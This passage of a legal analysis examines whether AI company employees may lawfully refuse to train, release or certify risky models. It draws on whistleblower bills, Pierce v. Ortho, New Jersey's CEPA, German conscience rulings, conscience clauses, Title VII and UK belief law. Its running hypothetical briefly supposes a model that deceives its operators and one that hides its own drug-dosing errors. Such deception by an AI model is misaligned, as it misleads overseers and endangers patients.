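The federal bill would protect two kinds of act: giving information to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a person at the company with authority to act on it, and starting, testifying in or assisting an official investigation. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if there was no final decision after 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, with double back pay and legal costs. Employers could not make staff waive these rights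 or take disputes to arbitration first.

The bill does not mention refusal. If a researcher told a manager, "I won't release this model, because it could help people make weapons," the bill might protect the explanation as information given to a supervisor. But the company could still fire the researcher if it proved that the refusal was the reason.

As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text that June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. S. 1792 itself will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

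### A proposed refusal clause

In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, suggested adding a right to refuse. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) contains a draft clause that would protect a person who refuses a directive they reasonably believe would require them to violate a federal law or regulation, or a state law or regulation related to AI.

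This would fix the main problem with California's rule. The researcher ordered to release the model on Friday could rely on a reasonable reading of the company's framework, even if a judge later preferred the company's reading. The clause covers state AI laws, so a breach of SB 53 would count.

Some other proposals would make the right more useful to AI staff. Gitau and colleagues would count equity in double back pay, since it makes up 44 to 57 percent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures. They would treat an employer's withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and would let people keep their jobs during a lawsuit if there was reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated. They would also extend the bill to outside evaluators who test a company's models under a written agreement.

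But the clause protects only people who believe an order is illegal. It would not help a researcher who thinks a release is lawful but could kill people. The table compares the existing and proposed rules.

| Rule | Disclosing a violation | Disclosing a lawful danger | Refusing an illegal task | Refusing a lawful but dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Yes, on reasonable belief | No | Only if the task would in fact break the law | No |
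| SB 53, sections 1107 to 1107.2 | Violations of SB 53, on reasonable belief | Catastrophic risks only | No | No |
| S.1792 | Federal law, on reasonable belief | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No | No |
| S.1792 with the AIWI and CARMA changes | Federal law and state AI law, on reasonable belief | Yes | Yes, on reasonable belief | No |

Congress could close the gap by tying the refusal clause to the bill's definition of an AI violation. A person could then refuse to take part in what they reasonably believed was a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no other law forbade it. Gitau and colleagues come close to this when they describe the problem, objecting that the bill does not protect refusals to violate "the Act", but their draft clause is narrower.

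Companies would have a serious objection to the wider version. Gitau and colleagues criticize the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because nobody knows what an appropriate response is and courts might need years to decide. They want to delete it so that whistleblowers need only show a danger. For disclosure, the phrase's vagueness mostly means that a regulator receives some reports that lead nowhere. If the phrase also governed refusal, a company might have to keep paying employees who refused lawful work while the courts decided what it meant.

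### New rules would create new grounds for refusal

A legislature can also widen the right to refuse without mentioning refusal, by outlawing additional dangerous tasks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three federal proposals that would do this: a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

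If the MONITOR Act became law, a researcher in California who refused to release an unapproved model would have a simple case under section 1102.5(c). The judge would only have to check whether the company had approval, and the researcher would not have to interpret a vague promise or predict how many people the model might hurt.

Approval would also make refusal harder to defend. Releasing an approved model would normally be lawful, so a researcher who still thought it too dangerous could not call the order to release it illegal. The company could fire the researcher for refusing unless the law recognized some other ground, such as a duty under professional ethics.

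## A drug researcher who refused: Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at a New Jersey drug company, cited her professional ethics when she refused to keep developing a medicine. No law clearly forbade the work. She lost her case, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), but in deciding it the New Jersey Supreme Court created a new right for employees who refuse orders. The case is a close precedent for AI researchers because Pierce also objected to research that could hurt people only at a later stage.

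### The saccharin in the drops

Pierce joined Ortho Pharmaceutical in 1971 and two years later became its director of research on therapeutic drugs. Her job included setting up procedures to test whether those drugs were safe. She was an at-will employee and had signed only a secrecy agreement.

In the spring of 1975, Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhea in infants, children and old people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that scientists then suspected of causing cancer, at 44 times the concentration the government allowed in a 12-ounce soda. The formula was consistent with one already on sale in Europe, but the team agreed that it was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months.

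By late March everyone on the team except Pierce had decided to go ahead anyway, apparently because the marketing division told them to. Ortho would apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memo in April. In May she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. She thought it was wrong to test this formula on children or old people when a better one might soon be available.

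Pierce did not claim to know that saccharin was harmful. When a lawyer later asked whether she had thought the plan unsafe, she said she "didn't know" and called the question controversial. She also accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his own opinion.

Pasquale took her off the project and asked her to choose others. They met again on June 16, and she left believing that he doubted her competence and that the company would demote her, although her salary would stay the same. She resigned the next day in a letter that did not mention loperamide.

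She then sued for damages, arguing that her oath, the ethical standards of doctors, and the laws protecting public health barred her from doing what Ortho demanded. The trial judge thought Ortho might have pushed her into resigning, but ruled for the company because her employment was at will. An appeals court ordered a full trial. In July 1980 the Supreme Court ruled six to one for Ortho, even though it assumed in Pierce's favor that she had lost her job solely because of the dispute.

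### The public-policy exception

Before ruling against Pierce, the court changed New Jersey law. Courts in some other states had already begun to limit at-will dismissal. In 1959 a California court let an employee sue after his employer fired him for refusing to give false answers to a legislative committee. In 1980 California's Supreme Court did the same for a man who said his employer fired him for refusing to help fix prices. But Alabama's courts had rejected a lawsuit by a woman who alleged a hospital fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

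With Pierce, New Jersey joined the states that allowed such suits. The court ruled that an employer may not dismiss an employee for declining an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy", a rule known as the public-policy exception to at-will employment. The mandate can come from a statute, a regulation or a court decision. The employee can sue for breach of contract or in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and a tort suit also allows punitive damages. But the employee has to point to a specific expression of public policy, or the judge can end the case before trial.

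A professional code of ethics may sometimes also express public policy. The court reasoned that professionals have a duty to follow their codes as well as the law, and that this duty may oblige them to refuse an order. It quoted a legal scholar's example of an engineer whose employer threatens to fire him unless he falsifies his conclusions or approves a product that falls below minimum standards. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not count as public policy, and an employee's personal morals do not count.

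### Why Pierce lost

Pierce relied on a line of the Hippocratic oath in which doctors promise never to do harm. The court thought this too general to forbid laboratory research or an application to the FDA. Nobody could take the drug until the FDA had considered the application, and Pierce did not claim that preparing the application was unethical in itself. The court said the case would have been very different if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human trials anyway.

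The court also saw the dispute as a disagreement between doctors. Pierce's lawyer conceded that she would not offer expert evidence that the formula was dangerous. Without such evidence, the court said, Pierce was objecting to controversial research that might benefit people, and no public policy forbade such research.

The court also feared that a ruling for Pierce would let any researcher block a project. "Chaos would result", it wrote, if one doctor's conscience could determine whether research continued. The court added that employees may still refuse work they consider unethical, but under its ruling the employer may then dismiss them.

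### Pashman's dissent

Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial under it. He pointed to detailed codes on human experiments that already existed. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in the 1960s, investigators were to stop research they judged might harm the person they were studying. The American Medical Association (AMA) had endorsed the declaration, and the FDA used it as a minimum standard for some foreign studies. The AMA's own guidelines and the Nuremberg Code, which an American military tribunal wrote after the Second World War, also relied on the doctor's judgement about safety. New Jersey could also revoke a doctor's license for gross malpractice that endangered life. Pashman thought Pierce might have found a clear mandate in any of these.

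The majority replied that she had relied only on the oath. Pashman pointed out that her complaint also mentioned the ethical standards of physicians. She could hardly have tailored it to a test the court had not yet announced.

He also denied that Pierce was asking for a veto over the project. She wanted to stay out of it without losing her job, and Ortho had been able to continue by reassigning staff. He did not think the FDA made conscientious doctors unnecessary, because the agency would review the formula Ortho submitted and might never learn that a safer one was perhaps three months away.

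Pashman's sharpest criticism was about timing. He asked whether Pierce should have waited until the first infant was in front of her, ready for the first dose. He argued that a young lawyer who learns that the firm plans to use perjured testimony should be able to object before a partner orders work on it to begin. Otherwise an employer could prevent dissent by giving each order at the last moment. The majority denied requiring imminent harm, but it stressed that no one was at risk when Pierce stopped work.

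He would also have let her argue that when a drug company hires a doctor, it implicitly promises not to fire her for an honest ethical judgement.

Pashman was right that Pierce's refusal was not a veto, since the project went on without her, and that she deserved a chance to meet the new test. The codes he cites help her less than he suggests, because they mostly concern experiments on people, and Ortho was still preparing to ask for permission to run them. If she had gone to trial without evidence of saccharin's danger, she might well have lost there.

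### Warthen's refusal to give dialysis

Pierce's oath was too general, but a nurse who could cite a specific passage on refusal also lost, in *Warthen v. Toms River Community Mem. Hosp* (1985), decided by the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division. Corrine Warthen had worked at the hospital for eleven years, the last three in its kidney dialysis unit. In 1982 her supervisor repeatedly assigned her to a terminally ill man who had lost two limbs. By her account, she twice had to stop his dialysis because he suffered cardiac arrest and severe internal bleeding.

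Warthen told the head nurse she had "moral, medical, and philosophical objections" to continuing, and the head nurse gave her other work. When the head nurse later assigned her to the same patient, she refused again. His doctor explained that the family wanted him kept alive and that he would die without dialysis. She still refused, and the hospital fired her.

The American Nurses Association's code said that a nurse personally opposed to a procedure "is justified in refusing to participate" if she gives enough notice for others to take over. Warthen believed she had given enough notice. But the court held that this passage benefited only the nurse, while public policy favored preserving life and respecting patients' wishes about treatment. Another passage in the code said nurses should respect the dying as much as those who would recover. The court also noted that Warthen had not mentioned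 the code when she refused, and concluded that she had acted on her personal morals.

This is a harsh result for someone who followed her profession's own instructions on how to refuse. But the court reasoned that a patient needed treatment to survive, and that a hospital could not function if staff chose whom to treat according to their beliefs about the right to live. A researcher who refuses to release an AI model does not usually leave anyone without urgent care, so the company would have to argue that the public needs the model, which is harder to show.

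### The Conscientious Employee Protection Act

In 1986 New Jersey put the principle of *Pierce* into a statute, the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. Its text, as it appears in the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, CHAPTER 98* (1997), protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that the employee reasonably believes:

- violates a law, rule or regulation;
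- is fraudulent or criminal; or
- is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on public health, safety or welfare, or on protecting the environment.

Refusing is therefore protected on the same terms as objecting. An employee who reasonably but mistakenly believes an order is illegal can still win, unlike in California. The 1997 amendment also protects licensed health workers who refuse to take part in improper patient care, which can include a health care provider's breach of a professional code.

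The New Jersey Supreme Court clarified how far the third ground extends beyond ordinary illegality in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). Myron Mehlman was Mobil's director of toxicology. In September 1989 he spoke to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary in Tokyo about the health hazards of gasoline. According to Mehlman, one of them told him that the subsidiary's regular gasoline contained 5.7 or 5.8 percent benzene, a chemical that can cause leukemia. Mehlman said the company must reduce the benzene or stop selling the gasoline.

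Ten days later Mobil barred him from his laboratory, and in November it fired him. The company said that he had used company resources for his wife's publishing business and that the executives who dismissed him had not known what he said in Tokyo. Mehlman admitted using the resources but said a former superior had consented. The manager in Tokyo denied telling him the benzene level was so high. The jury believed Mehlman and awarded him about $6.9 million, half of it in punitive damages.

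The Supreme Court upheld the award by four votes to two, although no Japanese law at the time limited benzene in gasoline to 5 percent. It relied largely on a guideline from Japan's oil industry association that kept benzene below 5 percent. Companies treated the guideline as binding, and Mobil offered no evidence against the science behind it, so the court thought it worked much like a government regulation. The court also held that employees who object do not need to know which source of public policy supports them, and that a danger to people in Japan counted as much as one to people in New Jersey.

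Justice O'Hern dissented. He thought Mobil's agreement to follow a private guideline could establish company policy but not public policy. In his view Mehlman, like Pierce, had objected to conduct that no clear public policy forbade at the time. Justice Pollock, who wrote the opinion in *Pierce*, joined the majority. The cases differ because Mehlman had evidence that the product was dangerous and a numerical limit it exceeded, and Pierce had neither. But O'Hern's worry about letting an industry write public policy is serious, especially for AI, where companies write many of the safety standards themselves.

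### Could a computing code of ethics be enough?

The New Jersey Supreme Court was stricter about professional codes in *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014). James Hitesman, a nurse, worried about an outbreak of illness at the nursing home where he worked. He complained to managers, called health officials and gave partly redacted records to a television station, and the home fired him. A jury found that the home had retaliated against him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. The court held that an employee must identify an authority that sets a standard for the employer's conduct. Hitesman had relied on the nurses' code and two of the home's own policy documents. The code told nurses to report poor care but gave no standard for controlling infections.

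Hitesman cited an earlier case about a pharmacist who objected when a grocery store closed its pharmacy on July 4 but stayed open itself. The court in that case accepted the pharmacists' code as an expression of public policy. The Supreme Court explained that state statutes and regulations also supported the pharmacist, and that his code applied to his employer as well as to him.

AI researchers have two obvious codes to cite. In its code, the Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2018), a professional society for computing, tells them to avoid harm, report signs of risk, and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not deploy it. Members of the IEEE, a society of engineers and other technical professionals, promise in their code to hold public safety "paramount" and promptly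 disclose factors that might endanger the public.

Both codes are meant to protect the public, so they pass one of the tests in *Pierce*. But they are addressed to individuals and do not bind an AI company, and their clearest duties concern disclosure, like those in the code Hitesman relied on without success. The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, "not an algorithm" for making them. An employer's lawyer would probably cite its instruction that professionals follow their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to, and accept responsibility if they break a rule.

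The ACM's sentence on deployment is the most useful to a researcher who refuses to release a model. But a company could answer that it reassesses the model every month, which the sentence allows. Neither code is likely to be a clear mandate by itself. Like the pharmacists' code, both would be more useful in support of a statute.

### The three tasks in New Jersey

Suppose the company fires the researcher, who works in its New Jersey office, for refusing. The order to start the next training run most resembles Pierce's case, since any harm to the public would depend on later decisions. The court in *Pierce* was reassured by the FDA's review, but no US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, which helps the researcher. However, without a regulator, the researcher also has fewer rules to cite, so a claim under the 1980 rule would probably fail.

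The Act would not solve this problem. It protects an employee who is reasonably mistaken about whether the run conflicts with public policy, but a judge must first find a public policy that is relevant to the run.

The researcher would have a better case if the company had promised in its published safety framework to pause training when a model deceives its operators. California's SB 53 would make that promise binding if the company were one of the largest developers. After *Mehlman*, a New Jersey court might well accept another state's law as the basis for a claim, and the researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the run would violate it. SB 53 could therefore protect a refusal better in New Jersey than in California, where a researcher who refused the same order would have to prove an actual violation.

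The result for the safety report depends on what the signature means. If it only confirms that the test results are accurate, the researcher and the company disagree about how to interpret them, much as Pierce and Pasquale disagreed about saccharin. But if it certifies that the researcher personally judges the model safe, the company is asking for a false statement, which is close to the court's example of the engineer who must falsify his conclusions. If customers would rely on the certification, the researcher might also reasonably believe that signing it was fraudulent, which is a separate ground under the Act.

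Two of the reasons Pierce lost would not apply here, because releasing the model would expose the public to it immediately, with no government review first. The researcher also has test results showing deception, whereas Pierce had only a controversy. But experts may disagree about whether that deception is dangerous, and under the 1980 rule the researcher would still need a specific mandate against the release.

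*Mehlman* suggests how the Act could supply one. If the leading AI companies had all agreed not to release a model with unexplained deceptions, treated the agreement as binding, and had broad scientific support for it, a judge might accept it as public policy. One company's internal policy would probably not be enough, since Hitesman's employer had policies too.

The case would be more ordinary if the model had a known defect, such as hiding its own errors in calculating drug doses. The researcher could then refuse to release it to a hospital without a warning. Mehlman had cited New Jersey's product liability law, which requires sellers to warn customers about hazardous products, and the court later listed that law among the sources behind his claim. Courts might disagree about whether the law covers AI models. Even if it did, the company could resolve the researcher's objection by telling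 the hospital about the errors, and the researcher would then need another reason to refuse.

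## Refusing on grounds of conscience: medical research and protected belief

The court that ruled against Grace Pierce held that an employee's personal morals do not count as public policy. German labor law gives a worker's own conscience more weight. Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled on May 24, 1989, in a case about doctors who, like Pierce, worked for a drug company and refused to help develop a medicine. American and British law also protect conscience, but mainly for particular medical activities or for beliefs that resemble a religion.

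### The doctors and the nausea drug

The doctors were developing a drug against nausea, a common effect of both cancer treatment and radiation sickness. A company document mentioned that a nuclear war could enlarge its market. The doctors feared that armies would use the drug to keep irradiated soldiers fighting. They refused to continue the research, and the company dismissed them.

The court defined a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, about good and evil, that a person feels absolutely bound to follow and could not go against without real distress. Germany's Constitutional Court had used the same definition since 1960 in cases about men who refused military service. The test is subjective, so a judge asks whether the doctor really faces such a conflict, not whether the drug would make nuclear war more likely.

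In *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, citing the 1989 decision, said that an employee must still describe a specific situation that makes the work intolerable in conscience. If the facts show a real conflict over the refused task, judges may not assess how weighty the employee's reasons are.

A German employer may normally specify the details of a job that the contract describes only in general terms. But it must do so fairly, weighing the employee's interests against its own, and those interests include freedom of conscience, which the constitution protects. An employer that knows an employee has a serious conflict of conscience must therefore consider it before assigning the work. If it does not, the order might not be binding, in which case refusing it is not misconduct.

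In 1989 the court named three things to weigh: whether the employee should have expected the conflict when signing the contract, whether the employer needed this particular employee to do the work, and whether many more such conflicts were likely.

### When the employer has no other work

The 2011 case shows how an employer may still be able to dismiss a worker who objects on grounds of conscience. In February 2008 a German department store told a Muslim shelf stocker to return to its drinks section, where he had worked before. He refused because he believed his faith forbade him to handle alcohol, even to shelve bottles, and the store dismissed him.

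The court held that the order did not bind him, even though other Muslims might see nothing wrong with stacking bottles and he had once done so himself. But the store could dismiss him, even though he was not at fault, if it had no other reasonable work for him that avoided the conflict. He had suggested fruit and vegetables, household goods, baked goods or pushing shopping carts. The store replied that alcohol turned up everywhere, even in filled chocolates, and that some departments needed specialists. The lower court had not established who was right, so the Bundesarbeitsgericht sent the case back.

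The court also considered employees who could have foreseen the conflict. An employee whose convictions change after signing the contract may rely on the new ones, but an employee who knew from the start that their beliefs would prevent them from doing all the agreed work normally cannot rely on those beliefs. The employer may also be able to insist on a short period of notice so that it can reorganize.

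These rules would help the researcher with the three tasks a good deal if the researcher worked in Munich. The researcher joined the company before its newest model deceived anyone, so an objection that arose from the deceptions would not be a conflict the researcher knew about when hired. A large AI company could probably find the researcher other work, such as studying why the model deceives people. But the company would have a fair argument against the researcher if they objected to every later training run, because the 1989 court counted the likelihood of repeated conflicts against the employee.

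Germany has also applied freedom of conscience to software. In 2005 its Federal Administrative Court sided with an army major who had refused an order to keep developing military software because he feared it would support the Iraq war. The major had to convince the judges that his distress was serious, so the ruling did not let soldiers refuse orders merely because they disliked them. If a soldier can refuse to write software on grounds of conscience, a civilian researcher should be able to make the same argument.

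### Clauses for named activities

A conscience clause is a statute that lets people decline a specified kind of work on moral or religious grounds. The main American example is the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church of Idaho. Congress passed the first part in 1973 and extended it in 1974 and 1979, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Federal Conscience Laws Fact Sheet*.

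The 1973 provisions concern abortion and sterilization. The Supreme Court had just legalized abortion across the country, and a federal judge in Montana had ordered a Catholic hospital to allow a sterilization. Congress responded by specifying that accepting certain federal health money does not authorize a court or an official to make a person assist in either procedure against their religious beliefs or moral convictions. Hospitals and other bodies that take the money may not punish health care staff for refusing to assist or for having performed a lawful abortion.

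The research provisions of the *Church Amendments, 42 U.S.C. § 300a-7*, are much broader. An organization with a biomedical or behavioral research grant from the federal health department may not discriminate against health care staff who refuse on moral or religious grounds to take part in "any lawful health service or research activity." Subsection (d) provides that no individual has to perform or assist in any part of a health service program or research activity that the department funds if doing so would violate their convictions.

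Subsection (d) is not limited to particular procedures or to doctors and nurses. On its wording, a programmer on a federally funded medical study could refuse to train a diagnostic AI model that the programmer thought immoral. A court might read the clause more narrowly, because the section's heading in the code is still "Sterilization or abortion". A researcher at a frontier developer could use it only if the health department funded the work, and these companies mostly pay for their own training runs. Congress added the research clauses a year before Pierce refused to work on loperamide in 1975, but the clauses would have helped her only if the project had received federal health money.

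The clauses are also hard for workers to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York held that a nurse could not sue her hospital under the Church Amendments for making her assist in an abortion. The government can withhold funds from an institution that breaks the law, but that does not necessarily give the nurse any money or a job.

Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* set up a regulator for fertility treatment and for all research on human embryos in the country. Under section 38, people with a conscientious objection to an activity governed by the Act, including embryo research, have no duty, "however arising", to take part in it. This includes duties under an employment contract. The objector has to prove the objection, though in Scotland a statement under oath is enough.

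The Act does not define "participate". The UK Supreme Court read the same word narrowly in 2014, in a case under Britain's abortion law. It held that two midwives could refuse hands-on work in an abortion but could not refuse to supervise the staff who did it. Under a similar clause for AI, a researcher might be free to refuse to start a training run but still have to manage the engineers who prepare the data for it. The American wording, "perform or assist in the performance", seems to cover more of the people involved in a task.

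A conscience clause is easier to pass and to apply when it names an activity. Legislators were permitting practices that many citizens thought gravely wrong, and a clause let them do so without requiring those citizens to take part. When the clause names the activity, a clinic also knows in advance which jobs an objector cannot fill. Naming the activity also limits the objection to the work itself. Under British guidance, as Frith (2019) summarizes it, doctors may object to certain activities but not to treating types of patient. For example, an embryologist can decline to create embryos for research, but a doctor who provides fertility treatment cannot turn away single women.

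A legislature could name AI activities just as easily. SB 53 already defines a frontier model, so a clause could let staff decline to train or release one. Some staff at Google DeepMind have asked their employer for a right to refuse work on moral grounds. The difficulty is that a clause covering both activities would let staff decline most of the work at a company that mostly trains and releases frontier models. A hospital that performs abortions also provides other care, so an objector can do other work there. A narrower clause might cover only work on weapons or the release of a model that has failed a safety test.

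### Accommodation under Title VII

American workers outside medicine have to rely mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids religious discrimination by employers with at least 15 employees. It also requires these employers to accommodate an employee's religion by changing the employee's duties, unless the change would cause the employer undue hardship.

Under a rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong count as religious if a person sincerely holds them with the strength of traditional religious views. An employee does not have to believe in a god or belong to a church to be protected. The rule follows Supreme Court cases about the military draft, in which men with no conventional religion objected to all war.

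A pacifist's conviction that killing is always wrong would qualify as a protected belief, but a worry about safety usually would not, even if the person describes it in moral terms. Paul Fallon, who worked at a Catholic hospital in Pennsylvania, refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good, and he believed that people should not harm their own bodies. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against him, treating his objection as a medical belief because he was really disputing whether the vaccine was safe. A court could rule the same way on a researcher who refuses to release a model because it might hurt people.

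If the researcher gets past that obstacle, the employer can still reject an accommodation that would cost it too much. Until 2023 many courts set that threshold at anything more than a trivial amount. The Supreme Court raised it in *Groff v. DeJoy*. Gerald Groff, a mail carrier in Pennsylvania, refused for religious reasons to work on Sundays, when the Postal Service had begun delivering Amazon packages. The Court unanimously held that an employer must show that the accommodation would impose substantial increased costs in relation to its particular business. Judges must consider the employer's size and operating costs. An effect on coworkers counts only if it affects the business, and coworkers' dislike of a religion, or of accommodating it, never counts.

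The ruling makes it considerably easier for a researcher at a rich company to get an accommodation for refusing work. If any of fifty engineers can start the training run, the company can assign it to a colleague at almost no expense. The company would have a better defense if the researcher were the only person qualified to do the work, or wanted the company to postpone the run. Title VII lets an employee stay out of the work without obliging the company to stop it. The employer can also choose among reasonable accommodations, so a researcher who asked to file a written dissent might be transferred to another team instead.

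### Exemptions from using AI

In 2026 workers began asking for accommodations involving AI, though they objected to using it rather than building it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) reported in April that law professors and employment lawyers were advising companies to take such requests seriously, partly because of the Supreme Court's new standard.

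Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, asked her employer, a large technology and entertainment company, for permission not to use AI in her work. Maus is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a liberal religious movement with no fixed creed. She told the company that AI conflicted with her religious beliefs for environmental and ethical reasons, and she consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister. The company agreed in mid-May, according to Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026), which quotes Business Insider. Maus told Business Insider that she now writes and reviews her code by hand, "which seems crazy to say". Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* repeats the quotation.

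Another worker, David Durman, received an exemption from using AI in 2026. Neither exemption sets a precedent, because only a court can do that. An employer may grant a request out of sympathy, or to keep a good engineer or avoid a lawsuit, without accepting that the law required it. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, makes the same point about Maus, whose exemption shows only that one company found the change tolerable.

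Lawyers doubt that many such claims would succeed in court. David Walton, who represents employers, predicted in May that the claims would probably fail, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI, Data, and Analytics Co-Chair Shares Thoughts on Religious Objections to AI* (2026). That week Pope Leo XIV published a major teaching document that called on employers to deploy AI humanely. Many of the lawyers Cullen (2026) interviewed for *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI, Faith Friction At Work* did not think the document gave Catholics a reason to abstain from AI altogether, though workers might still cite it to support a request.

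Maus's request was also easier to grant than the researcher's would be, because she could still supply the working code her employer wanted, if perhaps more slowly. The researcher objects to producing the trained model that the employer wants. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* advises employers to ask whether an employee wants to limit only their own use of AI, or also its use by other people or the whole institution. A researcher who answered that nobody should train the model would be asking for far more than an accommodation.

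### Belief and opinion in British law

British courts have worked out more fully how a moral belief differs from a view about the facts. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The test comes from *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson*, a 2009 decision of the Employment Appeal Tribunal. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, said that the company had dismissed him for his belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that followed from it. The appeal tribunal held that such a belief could qualify if it met five criteria:

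1. The person genuinely holds it.
2. It is a belief, and not just a view that the person has formed from the evidence so far.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior.
4. It reaches a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

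The second criterion goes back to a 2007 case, *McClintock v Department for Constitutional Affairs*. Andrew McClintock, a magistrate in Sheffield, asked to be excused from family cases in which he might have to place a child with a same-sex couple. He said that nobody had done enough research on how such children fared. The department refused, and he gave up his family work and sued. He lost because he had not told the department that he objected on religious or philosophical grounds. He had an opinion about the evidence, and he said that more evidence might change it.

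Nicholson's belief in man-made climate change also rested on science, and Grainger argued that a belief drawn entirely from empirical evidence could not be philosophical. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the first tribunal rejected this argument and found that Nicholson's views were more than an opinion because they affected how he led his life. The appeal tribunal upheld that decision, so a belief can start from evidence and still qualify if it includes a settled conviction about how to live. To win his case, Nicholson still had to face cross-examination about whether he really held the belief and prove that the company had dismissed him for it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010).

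Even tribunals have trouble distinguishing a belief from an opinion based on the available information. In *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions & Anor*, a doctor would not refer to transgender benefit claimants in the way they wished. A tribunal dismissed some of his beliefs as mere opinions. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that this was a mistake, but he still lost, partly because some of the beliefs as he had defined them were not cogent or serious enough.

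In May 2026 the appeal tribunal distinguished facts from morals more sharply in the case of Ricky Garrett, a member of a London ambulance crew. Garrett believed that people of all races deserve equal respect, and his employer accepted that the law protected this belief. He also told a colleague that he did not accept the idea of systemic racism. The ambulance service disciplined him over his behavior toward colleagues. The first tribunal found that the service had discriminated against him, reasoning that his denial of systemic racism followed logically from his belief in equal respect.

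The appeal tribunal disagreed. Equal respect is a view about how people ought to treat each other, while the existence of systemic racism is a question about how society works. In *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Garrett*, an article for a trade union law firm, Seery (2026) notes that somebody could believe both in equal respect and that systemic racism exists. European human rights law requires the expression of a protected belief to be "intimately linked" to that belief, and denying systemic racism was therefore not linked closely enough to a belief in equal respect. The barrister Pickard points out that the appeal tribunal did not have to decide whether a denial of systemic racism could qualify as a protected belief by itself.

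### "This model is dangerous" and "I must not help build it"

Suppose the researcher works in London and tells the manager, "This model is dangerous." Under *McClintock*, that looks like an opinion based on the present state of information, because it is a forecast that depends on test results, and the researcher might withdraw it if somebody explained the deceptions. But "I must not help build a machine that its makers cannot control" is a moral conviction. It concerns a weighty subject, is coherent and violates nobody's rights, so it could well meet all five criteria if the researcher sincerely held it.

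The company would then rely on *Garrett*. Another employee might share the researcher's moral belief and still start the training run, because they think the company can control the model. The company would argue that the two employees disagree about a fact, and that the refusal expresses the researcher's forecast, not the moral belief.

But that argument would rule out most moral objections, because hardly any moral belief tells a person what to do without some view of the facts. Nicholson's duties depended on what carbon dioxide does to the climate, and the German doctors' objection depended on a guess about how armies would use a drug. Garrett's two beliefs were also much less closely connected, since believing in equal respect gives no particular reason to deny systemic racism. A person who thinks it wrong to build uncontrollable machines, and that this machine is uncontrollable, has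 a direct reason not to build it. A British tribunal should probably accept that link, but no appeal court has yet decided a case like this.

How the researcher argues could decide the outcome. Someone who sends the manager twenty pages of test results and offers to start the run once the deceptions are explained sounds like McClintock asking for more research. The same pages would help in a claim like that of the chef who refused to cook the chicken, which depends on danger, not conscience. A researcher could make both claims, but would have to state the moral principle from the beginning rather than leave the manager to infer it from the data. The company could also ask why someone with this conviction had helped to train earlier models, and a good answer would be that those models had not deceived anyone.

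The order to sign the safety report raises a simpler question of conscience. The researcher does not believe that the model is safe enough, and the signature would suggest otherwise. An objection to vouching for something one disbelieves depends only on what the researcher thinks, not on any forecast about AI. Under Title VII, the researcher would still have to hold that conviction with the strength of a religious view, and most people's dislike of signing things they doubt would not be that strong. But an accommodation should be easy, because a colleague who agrees with the conclusion can sign instead.

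In Britain, even a protected belief would not automatically let the researcher refuse. The company could argue that it dismissed the researcher for not doing the job and would have dismissed anyone else for the same reason. If the researcher replied that the order put people with this belief at a disadvantage, the company could still win by showing that the order was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Releasing a product is plainly a legitimate aim, but the company would find it harder to show that ordering an unwilling researcher to release it was proportionate when others were available.

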